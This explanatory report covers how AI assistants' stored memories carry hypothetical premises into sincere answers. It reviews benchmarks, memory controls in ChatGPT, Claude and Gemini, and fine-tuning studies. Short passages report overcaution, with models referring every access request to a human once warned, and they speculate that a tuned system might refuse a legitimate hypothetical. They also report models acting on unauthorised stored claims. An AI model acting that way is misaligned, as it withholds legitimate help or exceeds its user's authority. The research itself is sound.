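| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o and Llama seem to be less affected by irrelevant memories partly because they make so little use of memories in general. Claude Opus 4.5's results are more encouraging, since it was among the better models on irrelevant memories and the best on useful ones. Across all 18 models, those that showed more of one kind of harmful influence tended to show more of the other, but neither kind was strongly related to how well a model used helpful memories.

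These rates overstate how often ordinary users would see such failures. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that favoured samples on which models failed, and then confirmed the failures on other models. In the first two groups, a model also failed a sample if any of its three answers was bad. If a model fails 53 percent of samples under that rule, its failure rate for a single answer is between 22 and 53 percent, depending on whether the same samples fail every time. The memories do seem to cause much of the leakage, because swapping them at random between samples cut the failures by a factor of two to 12.

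PersistBench tests stored beliefs and attributes, not stored hypotheticals. A note that the user believes something at least labels the claim as a belief. The motorway note states the limit as fact, which could make it more persuasive, although a model with good knowledge of German traffic law might reject it. The models PersistBench tested are also about a year old.

### Filtering by similarity

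A retriever commonly turns each note and each question into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *m* is the embedding of the note. A developer can set a threshold and insert only notes that score above it. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this and separately tried having another model choose the notes.

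| Selection method | Irrelevant memory failures | Stored belief failures | Useful memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0 | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Similarity threshold of 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Before selection by a model | 50% | not given | 19% |
| After selection by a model | 31% | nearly unchanged | 27% |

At the 60 percent threshold, the assistant has almost no memory left. The selecting model has a milder tradeoff. It lowers the failure rate with irrelevant memories by 19 points and raises it with useful ones by eight, but it barely changes the failure rate with beliefs. The beliefs in those samples are usually on the same subject as the question, so a relevance filter tends to keep them.

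A similarity threshold alone may not keep a hypothetical premise out of factual answers. Suppose a user plans an imaginary trip on which German motorways have a 100 km/h limit, and the assistant stores that limit as a note. The note closely matches the later question "What's the speed limit on German motorways?", so a strict threshold could keep it and drop a true note that the user's car has a roof box. The retriever also needs to filter by status, including the supposed limit when the user returns to the imaginary trip and leaving it out when the user asks about the law. To do this, the system has to store each note's status and decide whether a question is about the imaginary trip or the real world.

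### Telling the model how to use a memory

If the note still reaches the context, the remaining option is to tell the model how to use it. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several system messages on five models. An instruction to ignore memories unless a correct answer strictly required them reduced harmful influence but also suppressed useful personalisation. The best balance came from a prompt that an optimising program had repeatedly revised using failed answers and the judge's reasons. Its instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact.

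General warnings of this sort can go wrong when the memory is the only source for an answer. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon had models decide on access requests using a stored note about Alice's role. Tagging the note "unverified" reduced wrongful approvals by very different amounts in different models. An instruction not to trust the note stopped wrongful approvals, but every model then passed every request to a human, even when the note was correct. With an official directory to check against, all three models tested made the right decision every time, whether the note was right or wrong. For a speed limit, looking up the law would serve the same purpose.

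Specific labels did much better than general warnings in tests by Zhan and colleagues. The researchers gave seven models a stored claim and a task they could complete only by relying on it. The user had authorised that use of the claim in half the cases, and nobody had in the rest.

| What the memory contained | Acted without authority | Completed authorised task |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
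| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A phrase in the sentence helped a little and a separate label helped a lot, without making the models worse at legitimate tasks. When a model assigned the labels in a full pipeline, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and completed tasks went from 139 to 140.

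However, those labels would not stop the motorway note, because they depend on who introduced the claim. Claims from the user get the label "authorised", those from the assistant get "attested", and those from a software tool get "unendorsed". The user stated the 100 km/h limit, so it would get the highest status even though nobody believes it.

### When later events contradict a note

Suppose the note gets through every filter, and a month later the user mentions having driven to Berlin yesterday in four and a half hours. An alert assistant would infer that something is wrong with the stored limit, even though the user never mentioned the limit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this sort of inference with memories that were once true. In one example, a user who cycles to work later asks how to recover from a broken leg.

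STALE has 400 such scenarios, with three questions for each. One is directly about whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes the old fact, as in a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is a request for something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week, but doesn't mention the change. In half the scenarios, the old and new messages concern the same attribute, like the user's city. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects cycling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each half, in that order.

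| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the outdated assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact still held, but usually accepted it when a question assumed it was true. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5 percent of cases with an outdated assumption, but 99 percent of those answers were still wrong, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle.

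Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem in response. Whenever new information arrives, a model looks for older notes it might affect, including notes on other subjects, and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one or mark its current value as unknown. The answering model can rely only on notes that are still active. CUPMem helped most with outdated assumptions. It was less effective at getting the model to act on a change unprompted, and Gemini did better at this without CUPMem.

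The "unknown" status would suit a retracted premise, such as the supposed flight delay. But a system tuned to distrust assumptions built into a question could over-correct. A user who writes "since we're assuming a 100 limit, when do we reach Leipzig?" in a new chat wants an answer based on that limit, and the system might refuse to give one.

### Storing whether the user supposed or asserted it

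Several recent systems attach a source to each memory. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) records whether a note came from a scan, an inference, a document, a dialogue or manual entry, with a timestamp and a pointer to the evidence. The imaginary limit and the user's real address would both be correctly labelled "dialogue", so the label wouldn't distinguish them. The pointer is more useful because a model could follow it and find the word "suppose", if the product still has the old conversation. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) goes further and decides claim by claim what may count as a fact. It beat existing memory systems on LoCoMo and BEAM but used more computation when writing memories.

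*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) comes closest to a design that separates supposing from asserting. Each stored item has a role. Observed events and attributed reports are grounded in a sensor or an authenticated message, while hypotheses, unverified search results and the model's own prior knowledge are not. A rule prevents anything that depends on an ungrounded item from becoming an observation or a report, however often the system retrieves or summarises it. Before the assistant sends a reply, a checker looks for stored support for each claim about the user or the assistant.

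He and Yu tested their checker on 24 cases they wrote by hand. It let through none of the 19 unsupported claims without a qualification and kept all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19, which suggests that knowing where a claim came from is not enough. The cases were already in structured form, so no language model had to infer from a conversation what role each item should have.

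Handling a hypothetical correctly depends on that missing step. In He and Yu's example, a hypothesis starts as something the model believes without evidence, not as something a user proposes for the sake of argument. The message "suppose the limit is 100" would pass the authenticity check for an attributed report because it came from the user. The report would be accurate if it used the format's field for the manner of a claim to record that the user *supposed* the limit. If the writer left that field at its ordinary value, the report would state that the user had asserted the limit.

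The checker also covers only statements about the user, the assistant and their relationships. It could stop "You told me your route has a 100 km/h limit", but not "German motorways have a 100 km/h limit", which is a general-knowledge claim.

No published memory system appears both to store suppositions as a separate category and to have been tested on sincere questions the user asks later. Adding the category looks easier than assigning it reliably, especially to later messages and conclusions that no longer contain the word "suppose". For now, users are often best placed to recognise a stored note that is false, if the product shows it to them.

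## Letting users review and delete memories

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini let users see and change at least some of what they store. A user who finds "The user's route has a 100 km/h limit" among an assistant's stored notes can tell at once that it is false. But deleting the note may not be enough, because the premise remains in the chat where the user first supposed it.

### What each control removes

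The table shows what three common actions do in each product. It is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For editing Gemini's notes, it follows the instructions in Ellis's *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026).

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
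| Delete a stored note | The note goes, the chat stays | The note goes, the chat stays | The detail goes, the chat stays |
| Delete the chat | The chat goes, but a saved memory made from it can stay | The chat goes, but notes made from it stay | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers, but saved instructions stay |
| Turn memory off | The chats and saved memories stay | "Pause" keeps all notes, "Reset" deletes them all | The chats stay until the user deletes them or Google does so automatically, by default after 18 months |

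In ChatGPT, the effect of turning memory off depends on the setting. Turning off saved memories doesn't delete them, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules whatever ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information in the summary that users see. None of these settings deletes the chats, so if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new notes from them, including the motorway note that led the user to clear everything.

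ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the source. This is a poor choice for a false premise because the assistant might stop mentioning the 100 km/h limit but still use it to allow 5 hours 51 minutes for the drive. The user would then no longer see where the figure came from.

Claude stores its notes as separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete one at a time. On paid plans, it can also search past chats, which a separate switch controls, so deleting the topic about the drive doesn't stop Claude from finding the planning session. Some Enterprise customers still have an older version of memory, in which deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary. For other users, deleting the conversation can leave the premise in place.

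Gemini's Memory summary is the newest of these controls. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported its launch in November. The summary sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and users can edit them or view a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adults in the US with a paid AI plan, but both Keverenge and Ellis could open it in a browser on free accounts outside the US. Gemini also takes details from connected apps, and Google warns that deleting something in one of those apps may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

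### Temporary chats and separate projects

Keeping a premise out of memory is easier than removing it later. All three products have a temporary mode that adds nothing to memory, but they differ in what the assistant can read in that mode.

Before starting a temporary chat in ChatGPT, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories. Only the "Unpersonalized" option blocks them, and the user can't change the choice after the chat begins. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude's incognito chats don't read memory but can still read the preferences in the user's profile. Gemini doesn't personalise responses in temporary chats, according to Android Authority.

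ChatGPT's personalised option is convenient for planning the imaginary drive because the assistant can use a stored fact, such as the roof box on the user's car, without saving the 100 km/h limit. In Claude, the user would have to mention the roof box again. A sincere question is safer in a chat that can't read memory, because a false note can't affect the answer.

Temporary chats suit short hypotheticals better than long stories, which users may want to return to. Users can't reopen an incognito chat in Claude after closing it. ChatGPT lets users save a temporary chat, but this turns it into a regular chat, which ChatGPT may then use for memory.

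A novelist who wants to keep the conversation can instead turn off Claude's memory for that chat before sending the first message, although Claude can still find the chat when it searches from another one. ChatGPT has locked chats, which can use existing memories but don't pass new messages on to regular chats. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation.

Projects are probably the best place for a premise that the user needs for months. Each Claude project has its own memory, and ChatGPT has a project-only setting that stops chats inside and outside the project from referring to each other. A novelist could keep the Berlin seaport in a project used for every chapter and plan real trips outside it. But if the novelist asks about the real Berlin inside the project, the assistant still has the fictional version in memory.

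### From a list of notes to a profile

ChatGPT's notes were easier to check one by one when OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, because they were a list of saved details. In April 2025, the company added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began replacing both with a more capable version of that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the new system combines information from many conversations into a profile that it keeps revising. Users see a summary of this profile and can switch back to the list where OpenAI offers the choice.

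OpenAI states that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, as well as details from sources not listed individually. A user who finds no mention of a speed limit therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT has stopped using it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* adds that users can quickly find and delete a wrong fact they stated, but that the system's own wrong assumptions are the hardest errors to see. The motorway premise could lead the system to assume, for example, that the user likes to drive slowly.

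Anthropic replaced Claude's older memory, a summary updated every 24 hours, with a set of topics that Claude saves during the chat. Separate topics should make a false note easier to find. But because Claude saves during the chat, a note about the limit may already exist when the user writes "forget the 100 limit", so Claude has to notice the retraction and update the note.

OpenAI reports that the new version of ChatGPT's memory does better on all three of the company's internal measures. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores.

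| What OpenAI measured | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder gives a lower starting score of 31.4 percent for preferences, which is probably the figure for the original 2024 system.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that ChatGPT has gotten better at keeping premises out of its memory. The recall test measures whether it correctly uses relevant facts about the user. If ChatGPT has stored the imaginary limit as one of those facts, better recall could increase carryover.

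The third measure covers changes over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This is useful for a real trip, but if the trip was imaginary, the same kind of update could turn a planned drive into a record that the user drove from Munich to Berlin in 5 hours 51 minutes.

### What 2,050 stored memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what the older system had saved for real users. Regular ChatGPT users recruited through the research platform Prolific obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The histories of 80 participants contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, and these entries belonged to 65 of the participants.

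To find out who had started each update, Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained an explicit request. ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent of updates without being asked. The search could miss requests worded differently, so the true share of unrequested updates may be a little lower. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the old system as relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something.

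The researchers then had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent of entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One participant had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

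Two researchers rated 50 examples and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time. Some of ChatGPT's low ratings may be too low, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that participants had uploaded.

The 65 participants had an average of about 32 entries each, of which one or two had no support. Users who review their memories therefore have to pick out a few bad entries from a mostly accurate list. They didn't ask for most of the entries, so they can't find the bad ones by recalling what they told the assistant to save.

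The motorway note would probably have passed as accurate in this study. One measure was the share of an entry's words that appear in the user's history, which averaged 84 percent. The user did write "100 km/h" and "limit", so the note would score well even though "suppose" is missing. Dash and colleagues didn't count suppositions that ChatGPT had saved as facts, so the 4 percent is not an estimate of how often that happens.

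The history also included earlier memories. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the average overlap was 47 percent. They suggest that existing memories may influence new ones. If so, a false limit could lead to more notes about long drives and early departures.

Imaginary plans may be especially likely to end up in memory because they look like real ones. Dash and colleagues found that 168 entries recorded something the user intended to do, and 68 percent of participants with memories had at least one such entry. A request to plan a drive from Munich to Berlin would look like such an intention, whether or not the user means to go.

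### Removing the motorway premise

The controls suggest the following procedure for removing a false premise:

1. Find the stored note.
2. Find the chat it came from.
3. Delete both.
4. Check the memory summary again.
5. Ask the sincere question in a new chat.

A user looking for a memory to delete should check for conclusions drawn from the premise, such as the drive time, as well as the premise itself. Asking the assistant what it remembers can help, but Ellis found that Gemini's answers were inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

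Users may find it easier to start from a wrong answer and look for the memory behind it. ChatGPT sometimes lists the memories, chats, files or emails it used under "Sources", though OpenAI notes that the list may leave out some of the factors that shaped a response. Claude links to past chats that it refers to. Gemini can label an answer as using saved information, but the label is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

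A search for "100 km/h" should find the chat with the planning session, but the user may have archived that chat or returned to the imaginary drive in another one. ChatGPT may also find the premise outside the chat history, in a timetable that the user saved as a file or, if the user has connected Gmail, in an email telling the friend in Berlin to "expect me at 14:51".

Deleting both the note and the chat is the safest way to prevent carryover. If the user deletes only the note, the assistant may find the premise again in the chat, and deleting only the chat may leave the note in place. But deleting both also removes the fuel stop, the hotel and anything else worth keeping from that conversation. The user can first copy the useful parts into a new chat, leaving out any times that depend on the limit.

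Editing the note is sometimes better than deleting it. An edited note such as "The user once planned an imaginary drive with a 100 km/h limit" is true and lets the user return to the hypothetical. If the premise might be true, as with the supposed flight delay, deleting the note is safer than replacing it with the opposite claim.

Copies of a memory in other products need to be reviewed and deleted separately. Claude has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants, so a user who moved from ChatGPT to Claude may have imported the false limit too.

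OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so a deleted note may still be there an hour later. The memory summary can also omit details that ChatGPT still uses, so a note's absence from the summary doesn't prove that it is gone.

The user has to ask in a new regular chat with memory on, because a temporary chat that can't read memory could answer correctly even if the note is still stored. As in any test for carryover, the user should ask about a conclusion that depends on the law and not only about the law itself, for example "I'm driving 585 km from Munich to Berlin tomorrow, leaving at 9:00. When will I arrive?"

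For comparison, the user can ask the same question in an unpersonalised temporary chat. If the regular chat repeatedly answers 14:51 and the temporary one answers 13:30, a stored memory or instruction is the likely cause. One correct answer from the regular chat proves little, because ChatGPT doesn't consult past chats for every response. If the note affected one answer in four, and each attempt were independent, the probability of five correct answers in a row would be (3/4)⁵, or about 24 percent. The user should also delete any test chat that gave the wrong time, because it could become a new source of the same mistake.

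### Does deletion change later answers?

In a simple version of this test, Ellis told Gemini to remember two cats, then removed the detail from the Memory summary with the instruction "Remove the fact that I have two cats". Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it recalled that Ellis had made a change concerning cats.

That is one reporter's experience with one fact, but it suggests that a successful deletion can still leave a trace. A record that the user removed something about cats is harmless, but a record that the user "removed the 100 km/h limit on German motorways" would be less so, because it could imply that the limit had existed.

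A more reliable test would compare accounts that have the false note, accounts whose users deleted it, and accounts that never contained the premise. If deletion works, ChatGPT should answer sincere questions similarly in the last two groups. The tester would need to ask again weeks later, because ChatGPT keeps updating its profile from the chats that remain. OpenAI's three published scores don't cover deletion.

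Dash and colleagues' study doesn't report how often participants opened their memory lists or deleted entries. Those habits matter as much as the controls. As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of users review their memories, half of those notice a false premise, and 80 percent of those who notice it delete every copy. Only 8 percent of the affected users would then remove the premise, and the other 92 percent would depend on the product's automatic filters or on the model to disregard it.

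## Training models on withdrawn premises

If a model reliably disregarded withdrawn premises, users wouldn't have to find and delete every false note. Developers can try to teach a model to do this by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of a particular task. In experiments on related problems, fine-tuning has helped far more than giving the model instructions, but mostly on the kind of task it was trained on. Badly chosen examples can also teach a model to drop answers it should keep.

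### Pairing answers that change with answers that stay

A training example starts with some evidence and the model's first answer to a question about it. A later message withdraws part of the evidence, and the example ends with the answer that the remaining evidence supports. The table shows two examples, one with a user who normally drives at 130 km/h and one with a user who drives at 100 km/h to save fuel.

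| | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 585 km route, 9:00 departure, usual speed 130 km/h, supposed limit 100 km/h | 585 km route, 9:00 departure, usual speed 100 km/h, supposed limit 100 km/h |
| First answer to "When do I arrive?" | 14:51 | 14:51 |
| Withdrawal | "Forget the 100 limit" | "Forget the 100 limit" |
| Correct answer afterwards | 13:30 | 14:51 |

For the slow driver, withdrawing the premise removes one reason for the 14:51 arrival time but leaves another. The model has to recalculate the arrival time to tell the two cases apart.

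If the training data contained only fast drivers, a model could get every example right by learning to give a different time whenever a user withdraws something. It would then over-correct by also abandoning the slow driver's 14:51. If the data contained only slow drivers, the model could learn to repeat its earlier answer. With equal numbers of both, each shortcut fails on at least half the examples.

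*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, by Park, Lim and Choi, puts this in symbols. Let *E₀* be the initial evidence, *R* the withdrawn part and *E₁* what remains. If *f*(*E*, *q*) is the correct answer to question *q* given evidence *E*, then

E₁ = E₀ \ R

y₀ = f(E₀, q)

y₁ = f(E₁, q)

The answer should stay the same if *y₁* = *y₀* and change if it doesn't.

Some earlier datasets lack examples in which a conclusion still has support after a premise is withdrawn. According to Park and colleagues, DeltaLogic gives "Unknown" as the correct answer whenever it removes the support for a conclusion. A model trained on that data could learn to answer "Unknown" whenever a premise is removed, without checking whether other support remains.

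### How ten models handled a withdrawal

Park and colleagues tested ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks. They wrote one task themselves, a simple selection problem in which the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B, and it stays B when the user withdraws B's priority, because B also has the highest score. In the matching case, A and B swap scores, so withdrawing B's priority changes the answer from B to A.

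Before the withdrawal, the models got nearly every selection problem right. Afterwards, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same. The context still contained the original evidence and the model's own correct answer.

The 46.7 percent is an average across models with very different results. Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 97.8 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 91.1 percent, while OLMo-3 7B kept it in 0.2 percent. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-14B kept it in only 17.1 percent.

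OLMo-3's results are what one would expect from a model that drops the candidate along with the priority. When B loses its priority, such a model excludes B and picks the better of A and C. That rule gets every case right when the answer should change and every case wrong when it should stay the same. OLMo-3 scored 98.9 percent on the first kind of case and 0.2 percent on the second. Some models' written reasons show the same mistake. In one problem, S lost its priority but still outscored X, 837 to 774. Two of the Gemma models replied that X had "the highest score at 774".

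The other three tasks came from existing collections. In bAbI, the model tracks where people are from reports of their movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown given certain premises. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with and without asking the model for a brief reason before its answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
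|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Brief written reasoning helped on every task, but on the selection task the models still got about one in four answers wrong when the withdrawal should not have changed the answer. They did poorly on the logic problems partly because they often couldn't solve them even before a premise was withdrawn. On FOLIO, though, their accuracy rose from 63.1 percent before a withdrawal that changed the answer to 81.3 percent after it. The correct answer in those cases is always "Unknown", so a model that abandons its conclusion after any withdrawal gets them right without reasoning.

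An answer can also stay the same for two reasons. The slow driver's 14:51, like B's high score, has a second source of support, whereas the position of the fuel stop never depended on the limit. In the bAbI cases where the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn report is older or concerns someone else, so those cases mostly resemble the fuel stop. A model could handle them by checking whether the withdrawn sentence is relevant, but still fail when a conclusion has a second source of support.

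Unlike a hypothetical, all four tasks also use evidence that is invented and complete, so the model has no knowledge of its own to fall back on. If the fast driver had never mentioned a usual speed, a model trained on FOLIO might answer "unknown" after the withdrawal, whereas a helpful assistant would use the advisory speed of 130 km/h. The withdrawals in these tasks are also explicit and quote the exact statement, but many users leave a hypothetical without withdrawing anything.

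### Instructions compared with fine-tuning

Park and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in five of the models with instructions. The best type of instruction told the model to judge from the remaining evidence, and one version added "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." This type raised average accuracy across the four tasks by 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same and by 1.9 points when it should change. Generic advice to read carefully and answer accurately raised accuracy by 1.4 points when the answer should stay the same, so part of the 3.2-point gain may come from telling the model to take care.

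The effect of the best type ranged from a gain of 8.6 points on the selection task to a loss of 0.8 on FOLIO. These differences are somewhat noisy, because the models produced a separate set of first answers for the runs without instructions. In one FOLIO problem, the same instruction corrected Llama's answer but made the smallest Gemma model's answer wrong, because that model began to answer "Unknown" whether or not the decisive premise was still there.

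Fine-tuning the same five models had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for each task on 500 examples (1,000 for the selection task). In half of the examples, the answer was supposed to stay the same. The training rewarded only the answer after the withdrawal and included no written reasoning. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points.

| Tested on | Should stay, trained on the same task | Should stay, trained on selection only | Should change, trained on the same task | Should change, trained on selection only |
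|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | +44.5 | | +9.2 | |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-14B kept only 17.1 percent of the selection answers it should have kept before training, and 99.8 percent after. The models learned from the paired data to keep answers without getting worse, on average, at changing them.

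The gains mostly disappeared on tasks the models hadn't been trained on. Training on the selection task raised accuracy on those tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points when the answer should stay the same. The 6.0-point gain, on FOLIO, depends heavily on Gemma 3 4B, which gained 23.4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average gain on FOLIO would be under 2 points.

A model could therefore learn to handle withdrawn speed limits perfectly and still mishandle a withdrawn plot detail. Training on several kinds of task looks more promising. When Park and colleagues trained one set of weights on the four tasks in turn, performance improved on all of them, although the models sometimes forgot part of an earlier task unless its examples stayed in the training data.

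The improvement on FOLIO is also based on few distinct problems. The researchers made the 250 training cases from 82 original problems and the 500 test cases from 24, by renaming people, reordering premises and negating conclusions. No original problem appears in both sets, but 500 variants of 24 problems give less evidence than 500 separate problems would.

### What blocking attention can reveal

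A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. After a premise is withdrawn, a model might reread the evidence, or it might adjust its previous answer without checking anything. Park and colleagues investigated this by interfering with *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one.

They focused on the last token before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first word. They blocked that token's access to the evidence, the previous answer, or both in every layer. On the selection task, when the answer should stay the same, nine models averaged 51.3 percent with full access. Blocking the previous answer raised this average by 0.9 points, and blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points.

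This suggests that on the selection task the models use the evidence directly at that last step, and that the previous answer isn't what stops them from keeping B. But the averages combine opposite effects. With the previous answer blocked, Qwen3-4B improved by 22.2 points and Gemma 3 4B got worse by 17.9. The effects also varied by task, as blocking both parts lowered scores by 39.3 points on bAbI and by almost nothing on FOLIO.

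The model may have used the evidence even if the effect is small. The withdrawal message and the repeated question come after it, so the model may have copied information from the evidence into its representations of those later words, which the last token can still attend to. Tokens in the reply also kept full access to the evidence. The comparison with the unblocked runs is only a rough one, because those runs used different software and separately produced first answers.

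Fine-tuned models were generally less sensitive to blocking. They might spread the relevant information over more tokens, or have learned regularities in the task that make the evidence less necessary. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuned models reconsider what remains. Their poor results on tasks they hadn't practised are better evidence on that question, and suggest that much of what they learned was specific to the task.

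### Training on conversations that contain errors

After a user moves on from a hypothetical, the conversation still contains statements that are false in the real world. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer correctly despite such statements. They use "pigeonholing" to mean that a model gets stuck on answers already in its context. In their conversations, either the user ("I think the correct answer is...") or the assistant had given a wrong answer earlier, and nobody had corrected it. None of these conversations involved a hypothetical.

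Earlier wrong replies also lowered the scores of strong models. On 43 problems about shapes, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6 to 16.6 percent after two wrong replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.9 to 38.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 84.6 to 79.3. In tests of small open models, more wrong replies lowered scores further. Averaged over six sets of questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 41.2 percent with no errors in the context, 24.2 after one wrong reply and 15.7 after five. A dozen replies about an imaginary drive, all based on the 100 km/h limit, could have a similar cumulative effect.

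Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The researchers planted wrong answers in the prompts, so a model that repeated them received no reward, and they used the same training on ordinary prompts as the baseline.

They trained three small models on science questions and tested them on these and two harder sets of logical and academic questions. They also trained the models on questions about people's beliefs and intentions, and tested them on these and two other sets of social questions. The next table gives average accuracy in percent when the context contains errors.

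| Model and questions | Wrong earlier replies, ordinary training | Wrong earlier replies, training with errors | Wrong user suggestion, ordinary training | Wrong user suggestion, training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical | 39.5 | 42.8 | 12.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 46.3 | 62.7 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 28.8 | 46.4 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 24.8 | 62.8 | 22.3 | 42.5 |
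| Qwen3-4B, logical | 58.6 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 47.3 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 61.0 |

Nam and colleagues report average relative gains over ordinary training of 43 percent when earlier replies were wrong and 60 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer. The second gain is so large partly because one baseline performed very badly. Ordinary training cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the science questions from 71.6 to 14.4 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer. Leaving out that model's logical questions reduces the average gain to about 46 percent.

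Training with errors does not reliably fix even the problem it targets. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on the logical questions. Before training, it scored 40.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a clean context and 17.2 percent after three wrong replies. Training raised the second score only to 17.7 percent.

In most cases, training with errors did little harm to accuracy on clean prompts. Compared with ordinary training, it changed accuracy on one set of social questions by a point or less. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 32.3 percent instead of 29.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and 45.5 instead of 46.5 for Qwen3-4B. Gemma 2 2B did much worse, scoring 14.1 instead of 20.7, though that was still above the 10.6 it scored with no training.

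With three wrong replies in the context, the trained Gemma model scored 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, oddly higher than its 14.1 percent without them. The questions have four options, so someone who rules out one wrong option and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time. Gemma may have learned to treat an answer already in the conversation as wrong and rule it out. The two Qwen models did worse with errors than without, so they show no sign of this.

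The training data would reward the shortcut of rejecting every planted answer, because those answers were wrong by design. Nam and colleagues did not test whether their trained models also reject correct suggestions. A developer could guard against this shortcut by planting correct answers in half the conversations, so that the model has to judge each one.

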